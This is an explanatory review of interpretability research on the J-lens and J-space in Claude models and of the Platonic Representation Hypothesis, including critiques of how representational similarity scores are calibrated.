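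The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J(ℓ) is the identity matrix. The two lenses agree closely near the end of a model but diverge in earlier layers. On a two-step question with the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave fragments such as "vah" below layer 58 (layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth). The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's output from each layer, showed "red" from layer 38 onwards and so skipped the intermediate step.

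The J-lens predicts the next token less accurately than the other two lenses, but it is better at finding the intermediate concepts a model uses. In all six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues tested, it ranked known intermediate concepts higher, and swapping concepts along its directions changed the model's answer more often. In later layers the logit lens recovers much of the same content, so the earlier readings of English words in multilingual models remain valid.

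### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than a state has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens directions can reproduce almost any state, and in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time. They write a state as

h = a₁v₁ + … + a_k v_k + r,

where the v's are the directions for k different tokens, the a's are zero or positive, and r is whatever remains. The J-space is the set of all points that need no remainder, with k usually at most 25. The J-space part of a state is the nearest such point. Despite the name, this set isn't a vector space, since adding two points that use 25 different tokens each can give one that needs 50.

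Most of a state lies outside the J-space. The J-space part never explains more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain. Much of the rest seems to be bookkeeping. Using a sparse autoencoder to break the states into features, the researchers found features for the loop variable in a piece of code and for the first digit of a page range in a citation. The J-lens gave unrelated words for these features, but it gave "limit" in several spellings and languages for a feature that tracks numerical limits.

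### Bugs, proteins and a face

A J-lens readout consists of tokens whatever the input is, so finding words there proves nothing by itself. The words are informative when they correctly name something that appears in neither the input nor the output. In examples from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, Claude's J-space contained "ERROR" when it read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, and a protein's biological function when it read the raw letters of the protein's sequence.

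In a third example, the lens showed that the model had recognised a face. The appendix to the full paper describes the input as an ASCII face, a picture made of keyboard characters, so the example is evidence about an unusual kind of text and doesn't show that pixels from a vision encoder reach the same format. The logit lens gave mostly noise on both the face and the protein, so a meaningful readout was not guaranteed.

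The researchers also tested the Chinese prompt for the opposite of "small". The J-lens showed "big" and "bigger" along with the Chinese answer, and swapping these English directions for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This agrees with the feature swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These examples don't measure how close the states for equivalent inputs are, but they suggest that quite different notations can lead to content in the same word-based format.

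### Changing what a model reports and infers

In the simplest experiment on report, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer", which the model then named. To change the choice, they put the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" side by side in a matrix V and calculated

c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c),

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the state's two coordinates along these directions, and c_swapped is c with the coordinates exchanged. The rest of the state stays the same. After this swap, the model answered "Rugby".

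In another experiment, the researchers told the model that they might have injected a thought into it. They then added the direction for a word such as "lightning" while the model processed the question. The model named the injected concept in most trials and did not use the word elsewhere in its response.

The J-lens method picks directions by their effect on words, so their link to report is unsurprising, but it is less obvious that they should matter for silent reasoning. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor the answer, "8". But it does appear in the J-lens readout, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 two-step prompts like this, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

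The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would just insert "6". To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percentage points of depth earlier, as expected if the model identifies the animal before the number of legs. The steps also appeared in order in longer chains. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the readout first, then 42, then 49.

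These swaps show that J-lens directions can change an answer, but other directions that encode the same concept might do so equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the J-lens, by averaging the model's states over suitable prompts. They split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part.

| Test of success | J-lens directions | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed |
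|---|---|---|---|---|
| New item among the model's top five answers when it names its choice | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| New answer ranked first on a two-step question | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The remainder contained about 93% of the variance in the first experiment and 85% to 90% in the second, but it had much less effect. The last column is the strongest evidence because it suggests that most of the remainder's effect comes from later layers copying the concept back into the J-space.

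### Control by instruction

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether an instruction can put a concept into the J-space. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. The model copied the sentence normally, but "orange" topped the J-lens readout at several layers. When they told it to silently evaluate 3² − 2 instead, the readout showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

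This control is fairly crude. Merely mentioning a concept in the prompt, or telling the model not to think about it, put the concept in the readout almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Calling the concept irrelevant suppressed it better, but not completely.

An instruction can also add a label to the J-space while the rest of the model's state still encodes the actual input. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and asked it to imagine that the code was Python, and ran similar tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The name of the imagined property, such as "python", typically rose in the readout by several standard deviations. A probe for the property itself, with its J-space part removed, stayed within roughly one standard deviation of its normal value, whereas real examples of the property moved it by three to six standard deviations.

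### One concept, several operations

Much of the earlier evidence for shared use concerned one operation that accepts several kinds of input. Gurnee and colleagues tested the converse, whether several operations can use a single representation. They gave the model prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and made the same swap from "France" to "China" in each. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic argues that if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

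The full set of results is more mixed. The researchers tested 16 operations on countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps each. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap strength. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with number words. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was weak in the J-space.

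The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens. Wu and colleagues did change models' answers to sums written in numerals by adding vectors from English number words, which makes the second explanation more plausible. However, they used different models and took their vectors from whole sentences.

### What survives without the J-space

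The same information can affect some tasks through the J-space and others by a different route. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages that never named the language, then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked what the language was, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text.

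Line length entered the J-space only when the researchers asked the model for it. A model that continues a text with fixed-width lines must track how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the readout during this task, and swapping number directions did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65.

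To test a wider range of tasks, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Even the heaviest version of this removal hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgements or finding an answer in a passage. Performance on two-step reasoning fell to near zero. On translation, summaries, analogies and open trivia questions, it fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

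Anthropic describes this as deleting the J-space entirely, but the procedure removed ten directions at a time, and about 25 are typically active. Anthropic's summary also lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space, which fits the multiple-choice results better than the trivia results. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks the model can still do "automatic", and say they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

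### Layers, capacity and connections

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. They become coherent at about layer 38, and after about layer 92 they mainly show the next token. The layers between these two points roughly match the middle layers described by the semantic hub hypothesis.

Most of the evidence for these boundaries comes from the J-lens, but one experiment located the lower boundary without it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, the researchers replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries and varied the proportions. As the proportions changed, the state in early layers moved gradually from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country and then switched sharply to the other. So something changes at that depth, though the early layers may still contain concepts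 that the J-lens can't detect, just as the logit lens missed many that LatentLens found in visual tokens.

The J-space can hold fewer separate ideas than the figure of 25 active directions suggests. As the model read a list of unrelated words, the middle layers together held only about six of them at any point, and any single layer held one or two. With a list of 80 related words, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few. The J-space seems to have held the category, which the lens could show only as a collection of its members.

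Gurnee and colleagues then examined how widely the rest of the network reads these directions. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, but did not similarly amplify the directions that individual neurons write to. Some of this is expected, because the method derives its directions from the effects of later layers. A small set of attention heads also carries J-space content between positions. Switching off these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, but changed its most probable next token at only 5% of positions. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce the reporting rate.

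### The comparison with a global workspace

The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain that psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In it, many specialised processes run separately, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. The semantic hub hypothesis describes where equivalent inputs come to share a representation, while the workspace comparison describes what later processes can do with that representation.

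Gurnee and colleagues claim only a partial resemblance to the brain's workspace. A transformer has no clearly separate input processors, and information passes through its layers once for each token, without the recurrent loops that sustain a workspace in the brain. The researchers take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory, see strong parallels between the J-space and the global workspace. Both have limited capacity and wide connections, and both let many operations reuse one representation. They point out that the J-space has no dedicated units, since its directions run through the same neurons as everything else. They also want better evidence that concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing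 way, and propose showing a multimodal model an image at different levels of contrast to see whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. The experiment with mixed countries is a text version of this test.

Another of Dehaene and Naccache's proposals concerns holding information across a delay. In Anthropic's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with some unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the prediction across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged ideas with Anthropic during the study and used Claude to help with their first draft, so their commentary is expert but not an independent check.

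Like the logit lens, the J-lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token. For "photosynthesis", it gives at best the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this by constructing directions for about 12,700 whole words from the states just before each word. With these directions, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. Even a complete vocabulary, however, would only list concepts without showing how the model binds them together.

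Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the format consists of words because these models can produce only words. If so, a model that also generates images might develop a visual part of its workspace, which a lens based on vocabulary would miss.

Some evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that the method works on other models. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. He did so for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection that Anthropic commissioned. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, applies the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" ranked first in the readout at layers 22 to 24 of 34, before "legs" appeared, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This single readout,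 made without an intervention, supports the claim that the lens finds unspoken concepts in other models, but it doesn't show that those models reason with them.

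## The claim that separately trained models converge

Anthropic trained Claude, and Google separately trained Gemma. The J-lens gave similar readouts for both, but that doesn't show that the models arrange concepts alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks arrange things more alike as they improve, even if one has learned only from images and another only from text.

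What converges, in their account, is the kernel, a table of the similarities between all pairs of items:

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ),

where f(xᵢ) is a model's vector for item i. Rotating all the vectors leaves the kernel unchanged, so the hypothesis is a claim about representational agreement and doesn't require matching coordinates.

Huh and colleagues treat images and texts as different records of the same events, as a photograph and its caption can be. They also conjecture that models are approaching a single representation of how likely those events are to occur, separately and together. They name the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Models could agree for other reasons, such as similar training data, so agreement alone would not confirm that they are approaching such a representation.

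### Three pressures

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. One is that each new task a model must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for all its tasks. For example, a model that only has to tell fruit from vehicles can ignore colour, but it needs colour if it also has to answer questions about ripeness.

Another reason is capacity. If there is a best representation for a given kind of training, small models may each learn a different approximation of it, while larger ones are more likely to get close to it. The remaining reason is a bias towards simplicity. A very large model could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues propose that this tendency grows with size.

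These arguments make convergence plausible but not inevitable. A smaller set of workable representations can still contain very different ones, and the capacity argument holds across training methods only if those methods have similar best solutions.

### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for a simplified world, which consists of a sequence of separate events. A camera records each event as an image, and a writer records it as a text. The argument uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

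PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together in time, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Suppose a has a probability of 1% and b has a probability of 2%. By chance, they would occur together 0.02% of the time. If they occur together 0.2% of the time, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3.

Now consider a contrastive learner that sees pairs of images, some from nearby moments and some from unrelated ones, and has to tell which are which. It scores each pair by the dot product of the two vectors. The best possible score is the log odds that the pair comes from nearby moments, which by Bayes' rule is

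f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c,

where the constant c depends on how many training pairs come from nearby moments. If each event produces exactly one image and each image comes from exactly one event, two images occur together exactly as often as the events behind them. The same reasoning applies to texts. A model of the images and a model of the texts would therefore learn the same kernel, apart from the constant, without seeing each other's data.

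This argument needs strong assumptions. Events must be discrete, and the learners must have enough data and reach the best solution. The one-to-one relation is the least realistic assumption, since the description "five apples beside three apples" fits countless photographs. This relation also implies that people write about each event exactly as often as it happens.

A further condition ensures that some set of vectors can reproduce the PMI values. Huh and colleagues prove this for a strict version of the condition, in which no two different events occur together more often than chance would predict and the PMI values for different events fall within a narrow range. The invented pair above would violate this version. Huh and colleagues expect that a weaker condition would be enough.

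Most language models predict the next token instead of comparing pairs, so the argument doesn't directly cover them. Huh and colleagues ran a small test with colours that included a predictive model. They made one map of colours from the PMI of nearby pixels in photographs, and others from two language models' vectors for colour words. All the maps roughly matched how people perceive differences between colours, though the language maps covered only 20 words.

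### The mutual-neighbour score

To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues find each item's k nearest neighbours in both models and calculate the share that the two lists have in common. The mutual-neighbour score is the average over all n items:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k,

where S_A(i) and S_B(i) are the sets of neighbours of item i in models A and B. In an invented example with five items and k = 2, an image model groups things partly by shape, while a language model puts the foods together.

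| Item | Neighbours in the image model | Neighbours in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Tomato, ball | Lemon, tomato | 0.5 |
| Tomato | Apple, ball | Apple, lemon | 0.5 |
| Lemon | Banana, apple | Apple, banana | 1 |
| Banana | Lemon, apple | Lemon, apple | 1 |
| Ball | Tomato, apple | Banana, lemon | 0 |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6. With so few items, this is only slightly above chance, because two neighbours picked at random from the other four would give 0.5 on average. The score depends only on which neighbours the two lists share, not on their order.

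### Images and captions from Wikipedia

The main experiment used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with k = 10. Vision models processed the images, and language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families processed the captions. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations resembled those of the vision models, and stronger vision models also resembled the language models more. CLIP models matched the language models most closely, as expected from their training on captions. The language models most similar to DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. That correlation doesn't show that the similarity improves performance, since a generally better model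 could score higher on both.

The scores were low in absolute terms. The highest was about 0.16, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Randomly chosen neighbours would score about 0.01, although choosing the best of many layer pairs raises even a chance score. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

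The result also depends on the measure. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. The trend became clearer as the researchers restricted the comparison to closer neighbours. They argue that it may not matter exactly how similar a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. That is reasonable, but the evidence then supports only the claim that models place the same items close together, not that they arrange all items in the same way. Even the neighbour score showed no strong signal when the researchers represented a caption by its last token instead of the average of all its tokens.

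In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had internal representations more similar to each other's. Sixty-one were ResNets, an older design, and many of these were trained on synthetic images. Differences in design and training data may therefore explain part of the pattern.

Huh and colleagues name several limits to their hypothesis. Images and text can't always convey the same information, since a text can't capture everything about watching a solar eclipse and a picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that agreement between models is limited by how much information the two inputs share, and agreement did increase when they used longer, more detailed captions. They also expect less convergence in narrow systems, such as one that only predicts protein structures, and have not seen the same convergence in robotics.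 Some of the existing agreement could come from researchers often aiming for human-like systems and building them for the same hardware.

### What the agreement depends on

In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), He, Trott and Khosla trained a linear regression to predict a language model's vectors for captions from a vision model's vectors for the photographs, and another to do the reverse. They measured the models' agreement by how accurate these predictions were on held-out examples, and found that it was highest in the middle to late layers of both models.

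Turning the photographs grey made no notable difference to the scores, but removing everything except the background lowered them substantially. Scrambling the words in the captions also lowered the scores, but only for predicting language from vision. This drop was larger than when only the nouns were kept, even though scrambling removes no words, so some of it may come from giving the language model ungrammatical text.

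Averaging the vectors of several captions for one photograph improved the match, up to about ten captions. The match did not improve when the researchers shuffled the pairs, so averaging alone does not explain the gain. These results suggest that the match reflects the content of the pictures. The experiment did not test whether the match gets closer as models improve.

### Stitching one network to another

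Two networks can arrange items alike without being able to use each other's states. Stitching tests this by joining the early layers of network B to the later layers of network A. Researchers keep both networks frozen and train only a simple map s between them, so that the combined network computes

A_late(s(B_early(x))).

The stitching penalty is the combined network's error minus A's original error. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak measured this penalty in image classifiers. It was at most about 3% for networks that differed only in their random starting parameters, and about 5% when one network had learned from labelled images and the other without labels. CKA scores for the second comparison ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Replacing a weaker network's early layers with layers trained on more data improved its performance.

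A powerful enough stitching map could learn the task by itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched in the early layers of an untrained network, and performance dropped sharply, especially at later layers. Stitching has the advantage of ignoring differences the task doesn't depend on. Adding 1,000 random coordinates to a state would lower its CKA score, but a stitch can discard them. The stitched networks shared an architecture, so the test doesn't show whether networks with quite different designs converge.

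Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a late layer of one small ResNet could often be stitched to a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. The two layers are unlikely to hold the same representation, so the stitch may produce some other input that happens to give the right answer. Successful stitching therefore shows that one network can use the other's information, but not that their representations match.

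### Linear maps between images and language

The connectors in vision-language models are also a form of model stitching, and the simplest are linear. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) used linear connectors to test whether image models and text models learn similar concepts. They froze an image encoder and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text, then trained a single matrix to turn the encoder's output into input vectors for GPT-J.

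The study compared CLIP, trained on full captions; a ResNet, trained to sort images into named categories; and BEIT, trained only to fill in hidden parts of images. All three conveyed visual properties equally well, such as whether an animal was large or small, but BEIT often failed to convey the exact category, such as hippo or elephant. With CLIP and the ResNet, the frozen models did about as well on captions and questions as versions with further training.

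This is good evidence that vision and language models organise some properties compatibly. But the map for BEIT has about 4.2 million adjustable numbers, and Merullo and colleagues trained it on a dataset of about 3 million captioned images. They also warn that parts of GPT-J's descriptions may be guesses. If the image vectors convey a beach, for example, the description might include a sandcastle that they didn't convey.

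Maps from language to vision work on the same principle. *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* (2024) uses matched images and captions to train a small network that projects a frozen language model's vectors into a frozen vision encoder's space.

### Translation without matching examples

All of these maps need matched pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement for text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages, usually for search. Its method, vec2vec, takes a large set of vectors from each of two models, made from different texts, and learns a map between the two sets using only their shapes.

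The method, vec2vec, trains networks to translate each set into the other through a shared space. The translated vectors have to be hard to distinguish from the target model's real vectors, keep the same dot products with one another, and return to the originals when translated back. The test, on texts not used in training, was whether each translated vector was closer to the target model's vector for the same text than to its vector for any other text.

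| Texts or models | Candidates | Share matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia passages, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Passages as in training, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The first three rows leave out translations among three models that all started from BERT, an older Google language model. Their vectors were already so similar that at least 99% of passages matched without translation. That similarity probably comes from their common origin rather than from convergence.

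For the other pairs, the results in the first row are remarkable because untranslated vectors matched almost no texts. But the conditions were favourable. Each model supplied a million vectors from the same kind of text, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs because training was unstable. For one pair, cutting one model's share to 50,000 vectors lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, and cutting it to 10,000 lowered accuracy to 1%. The CLIP test used CLIP's text vectors, so it did not involve translating between images and language.

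*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that a much simpler method is enough. The method sorts each set of vectors into about 20 clusters and measures how similar the clusters are to each other. If one model has two clusters close together and a third far away, the other model should have the same pattern, so the method can match clusters without access to the texts. It repeats this 30 times, uses the results to pair vectors roughly, and fits a rotation from one set to the other. Then it applies the rotation, pairs the vectors again, and improves the fit.

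With about 26,000 texts per model, this method matched 96% to 100% of held-out passages. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while Vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics processor. For one pair of models, the method sometimes found a poorer solution that matched about 90% of passages.

Since the final map is linear and close to a rotation, these models seem to arrange texts in much the same way. But the match is far from exact. After Dar subtracted each model's average vector, translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49 to 0.71 with their targets. That is close enough to identify the right text among thousands, but not to reproduce its vector. All these encoders also shared the purpose of placing similar passages close together. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and modality, so their results support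 a much narrower claim than the one about images and text.

### Models that predict the results of actions

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (August 2026) extended the hypothesis to models that predict what an action will do. In their system, a frozen encoder turns video frames into vectors, and a six-layer transformer, the predictor, learns to predict the next frame's vectors from earlier frames and actions. They trained predictors with different encoders in five simulated environments, including mazes and rope handling, and measured each predictor's agreement with a reference predictor that used the smallest DINOv2 encoder.

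In most environments, predictors with the encoders SigLIP and MAE came to agree more with the reference during training. Similarity between the encoders could explain this, so Li and colleagues compared the encoders directly. Agreement was usually lower between the predictors after one round of training than between their encoders, but it often rose again by the tenth round. The predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders over the same period, which suggests that learning to predict created some new agreement. Agreement did not keep rising when training continued to about 50 rounds.

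The predictor with a ResNet encoder never came close to the reference's arrangement, yet in one maze it performed about as well as predictors with the larger DINOv2 encoders, which agreed closely with the reference. It reached the goal in 76% of trials, and they reached it in 72% to 74%.

Li and colleagues also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, using small nonlinear networks to map between them. In the same maze, all six combinations of DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE succeeded in 72% to 90% of trials. In a harder environment with a wall, combinations that began with DINOv2 or SigLIP succeeded in 42% to 64% of trials, but the two that began with MAE succeeded in only 0% and 2%. The researchers attribute these failures to MAE's weaker planning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the complete MAE model succeeded in 56% of trials in that environment.

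## What the agreement scores measure, and what survives controls

Most of the evidence that image and language models converge consists of similarity scores. To interpret a score, we need to compare it with the scores we would expect from unrelated models and from models that ought to agree. Later studies have examined how much of the agreement that Huh and colleagues found is due to chance, what kind of similarity it reflects, and whether it still grows as models improve.

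### Three kinds of score

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' kernels, or similarity tables. Researchers subtract each model's average vector from all its vectors, compute the tables K_A and K_B, and take the cosine similarity between them:

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √( Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)² ).

Each sum runs over all pairs of items, including each item paired with itself. CKA is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other. Rotating a model's space or rescaling it evenly leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in one direction does not. The largest entries affect the score most, so a few broad contrasts, such as animals versus buildings, can dominate it and hide disagreement about details.

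Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, uses distances instead. Researchers list the distance between every pair of items in each model and calculate the rank correlation between the two lists. Only the order of the distances matters, so the RSA score can be perfect even if one model compresses all the long distances, which could lower CKA. Every pair counts equally, so RSA depends mostly on distances between largely unrelated items. In a set of 1,024 items, at most 2% of the 523,776 pairs join an item to one of its ten nearest neighbours.

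The mutual-neighbour score has the opposite limitation, since it ignores all distances and everything beyond the k nearest items.

### How width and depth inflate a score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that even unrelated representations can have high agreement scores. One cause is having many coordinates in each state (the width, d) relative to the number of items (n).

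Suppose two models assign each item d random numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In each table, an item's similarity to itself is about d. Its similarity to any other item averages zero, with a typical size of √d. In the numerator of CKA, the products for different items cancel out on average, but the n products for items paired with themselves are each about d² and add up to nd². In the denominator, the squares in each table add up to about nd² for items paired with themselves and n²d for the other pairs. This gives

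CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n).

When d equals n, pure noise scores about 0.5 because every item resembles itself in both models. In the model pairs that Gröger and colleagues studied, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. At a ratio of 8, noise would score 0.89.

Chance-level CKA is usually lower for real states than for noise of the same width, because much of the variation in real states lies along a few directions, giving them a low effective dimension. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula, based on effective dimension, for the average CKA when items are paired at random. If both models have an effective dimension of 50, the average for 1,024 items is 50/1,023, or about 0.05, however many coordinates the states have. The chance level for the mutual-neighbour score is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

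Depth adds to the problem if researchers report the best score over all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers between them. If the scores of unrelated layers varied independently and normally, the best of 768 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Two models with two layers each have only four pairs, and the best of four would be about 1 standard deviation above the average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller. But larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so chance alone can make agreement appear to grow with size.

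In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) dispute that the effect of width is only chance, because real representations are far from random. They argue that a wider space has more room for directions that stand for different features, so these directions interfere less and wide models become more alike. In their tests, the feature directions were closer to right angles in wider models, but the raw vectors were not. This could be a real effect of width, but the chance effect remains, because the formula for random pairings holds for any vectors, however structured.

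### Calibration by shuffling

To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues keep one model's items in order and shuffle the other's, so that a photograph of a cat might end up with a caption about a bridge. This leaves both sets of vectors intact and destroys only the link between them. They repeat the shuffle many times, calculate the score each time, and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

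s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two small models have a CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, while two large ones have a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.20, so the larger models agree no better after correcting for chance. If the reported score is the best over all pairs of layers, the researchers also take the best score after each shuffle, so that the threshold accounts for searching over many pairs.

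They then repeated Huh and colleagues' experiment on the same items, with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on Procrustes distance (the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of vectors to fit the other), the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the mutual-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85.

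The models' representations matched on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between those neighbours. A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall arrangement.

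Calibration is a weak test, because it only checks whether two models have more in common than would be expected by chance. Two models that both separate animals from buildings could pass it and still differ in almost every other way.

### When the correction removes too much

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction itself may have removed the CKA trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, so the best raw score can come from one layer and the threshold from another. Suppose one layer has a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.10, while another has a CKA of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.40. The best score is 0.50, but the threshold for the best score is at least 0.40, so the calibrated score is at most 0.17. The first layer would score 0.44 if tested alone. If larger language models contain layers with a higher effective dimension, the threshold can rise faster than the best score.

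They tested this in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over vision models, using the best CKA score over all layers.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead chose the layer in advance, either the middle or the last one, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence for it is weak because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families included only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend.

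### Ten neighbours among millions

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%. In such a small set, two models may pick the same neighbour because neither has a better candidate. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. With more items to choose from, a vision model may find another car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two choices don't match even though both are reasonable.

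Koepke and colleagues compared the vision model DINOv2 with a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, keeping the original 1,024 items as queries but searching for neighbours in larger collections. The mutual-neighbour score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Most of the matches left in the larger collections were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to filter out. Scores for two language models or two vision models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of one million and 15 million items, so a larger collection doesn't make agreement impossible.

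The remaining agreement is far above chance. Chance is about k/n, which is 0.01 for 1,024 items and 0.0000007 for 15 million, so the score was about 14 times chance in the small collection and about 12,000 times chance in the large one. (Koepke and colleagues give a multiple of about 800 for 15 million items, but that figure fits the chance level for one million.) Because chance is so low, a score can be thousands of times higher and still be far from convergence. Two identical models would share all ten neighbours in a collection of any size.

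The score stayed stable when the researchers increased k in proportion to the collection's size, so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items. Among one million items, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 on the ten nearest neighbours, but they still did on the nearest 1%. In tests with video and sound, in collections of up to 100,000 items, scores also fell at a fixed k and stayed stable for the nearest 1%.

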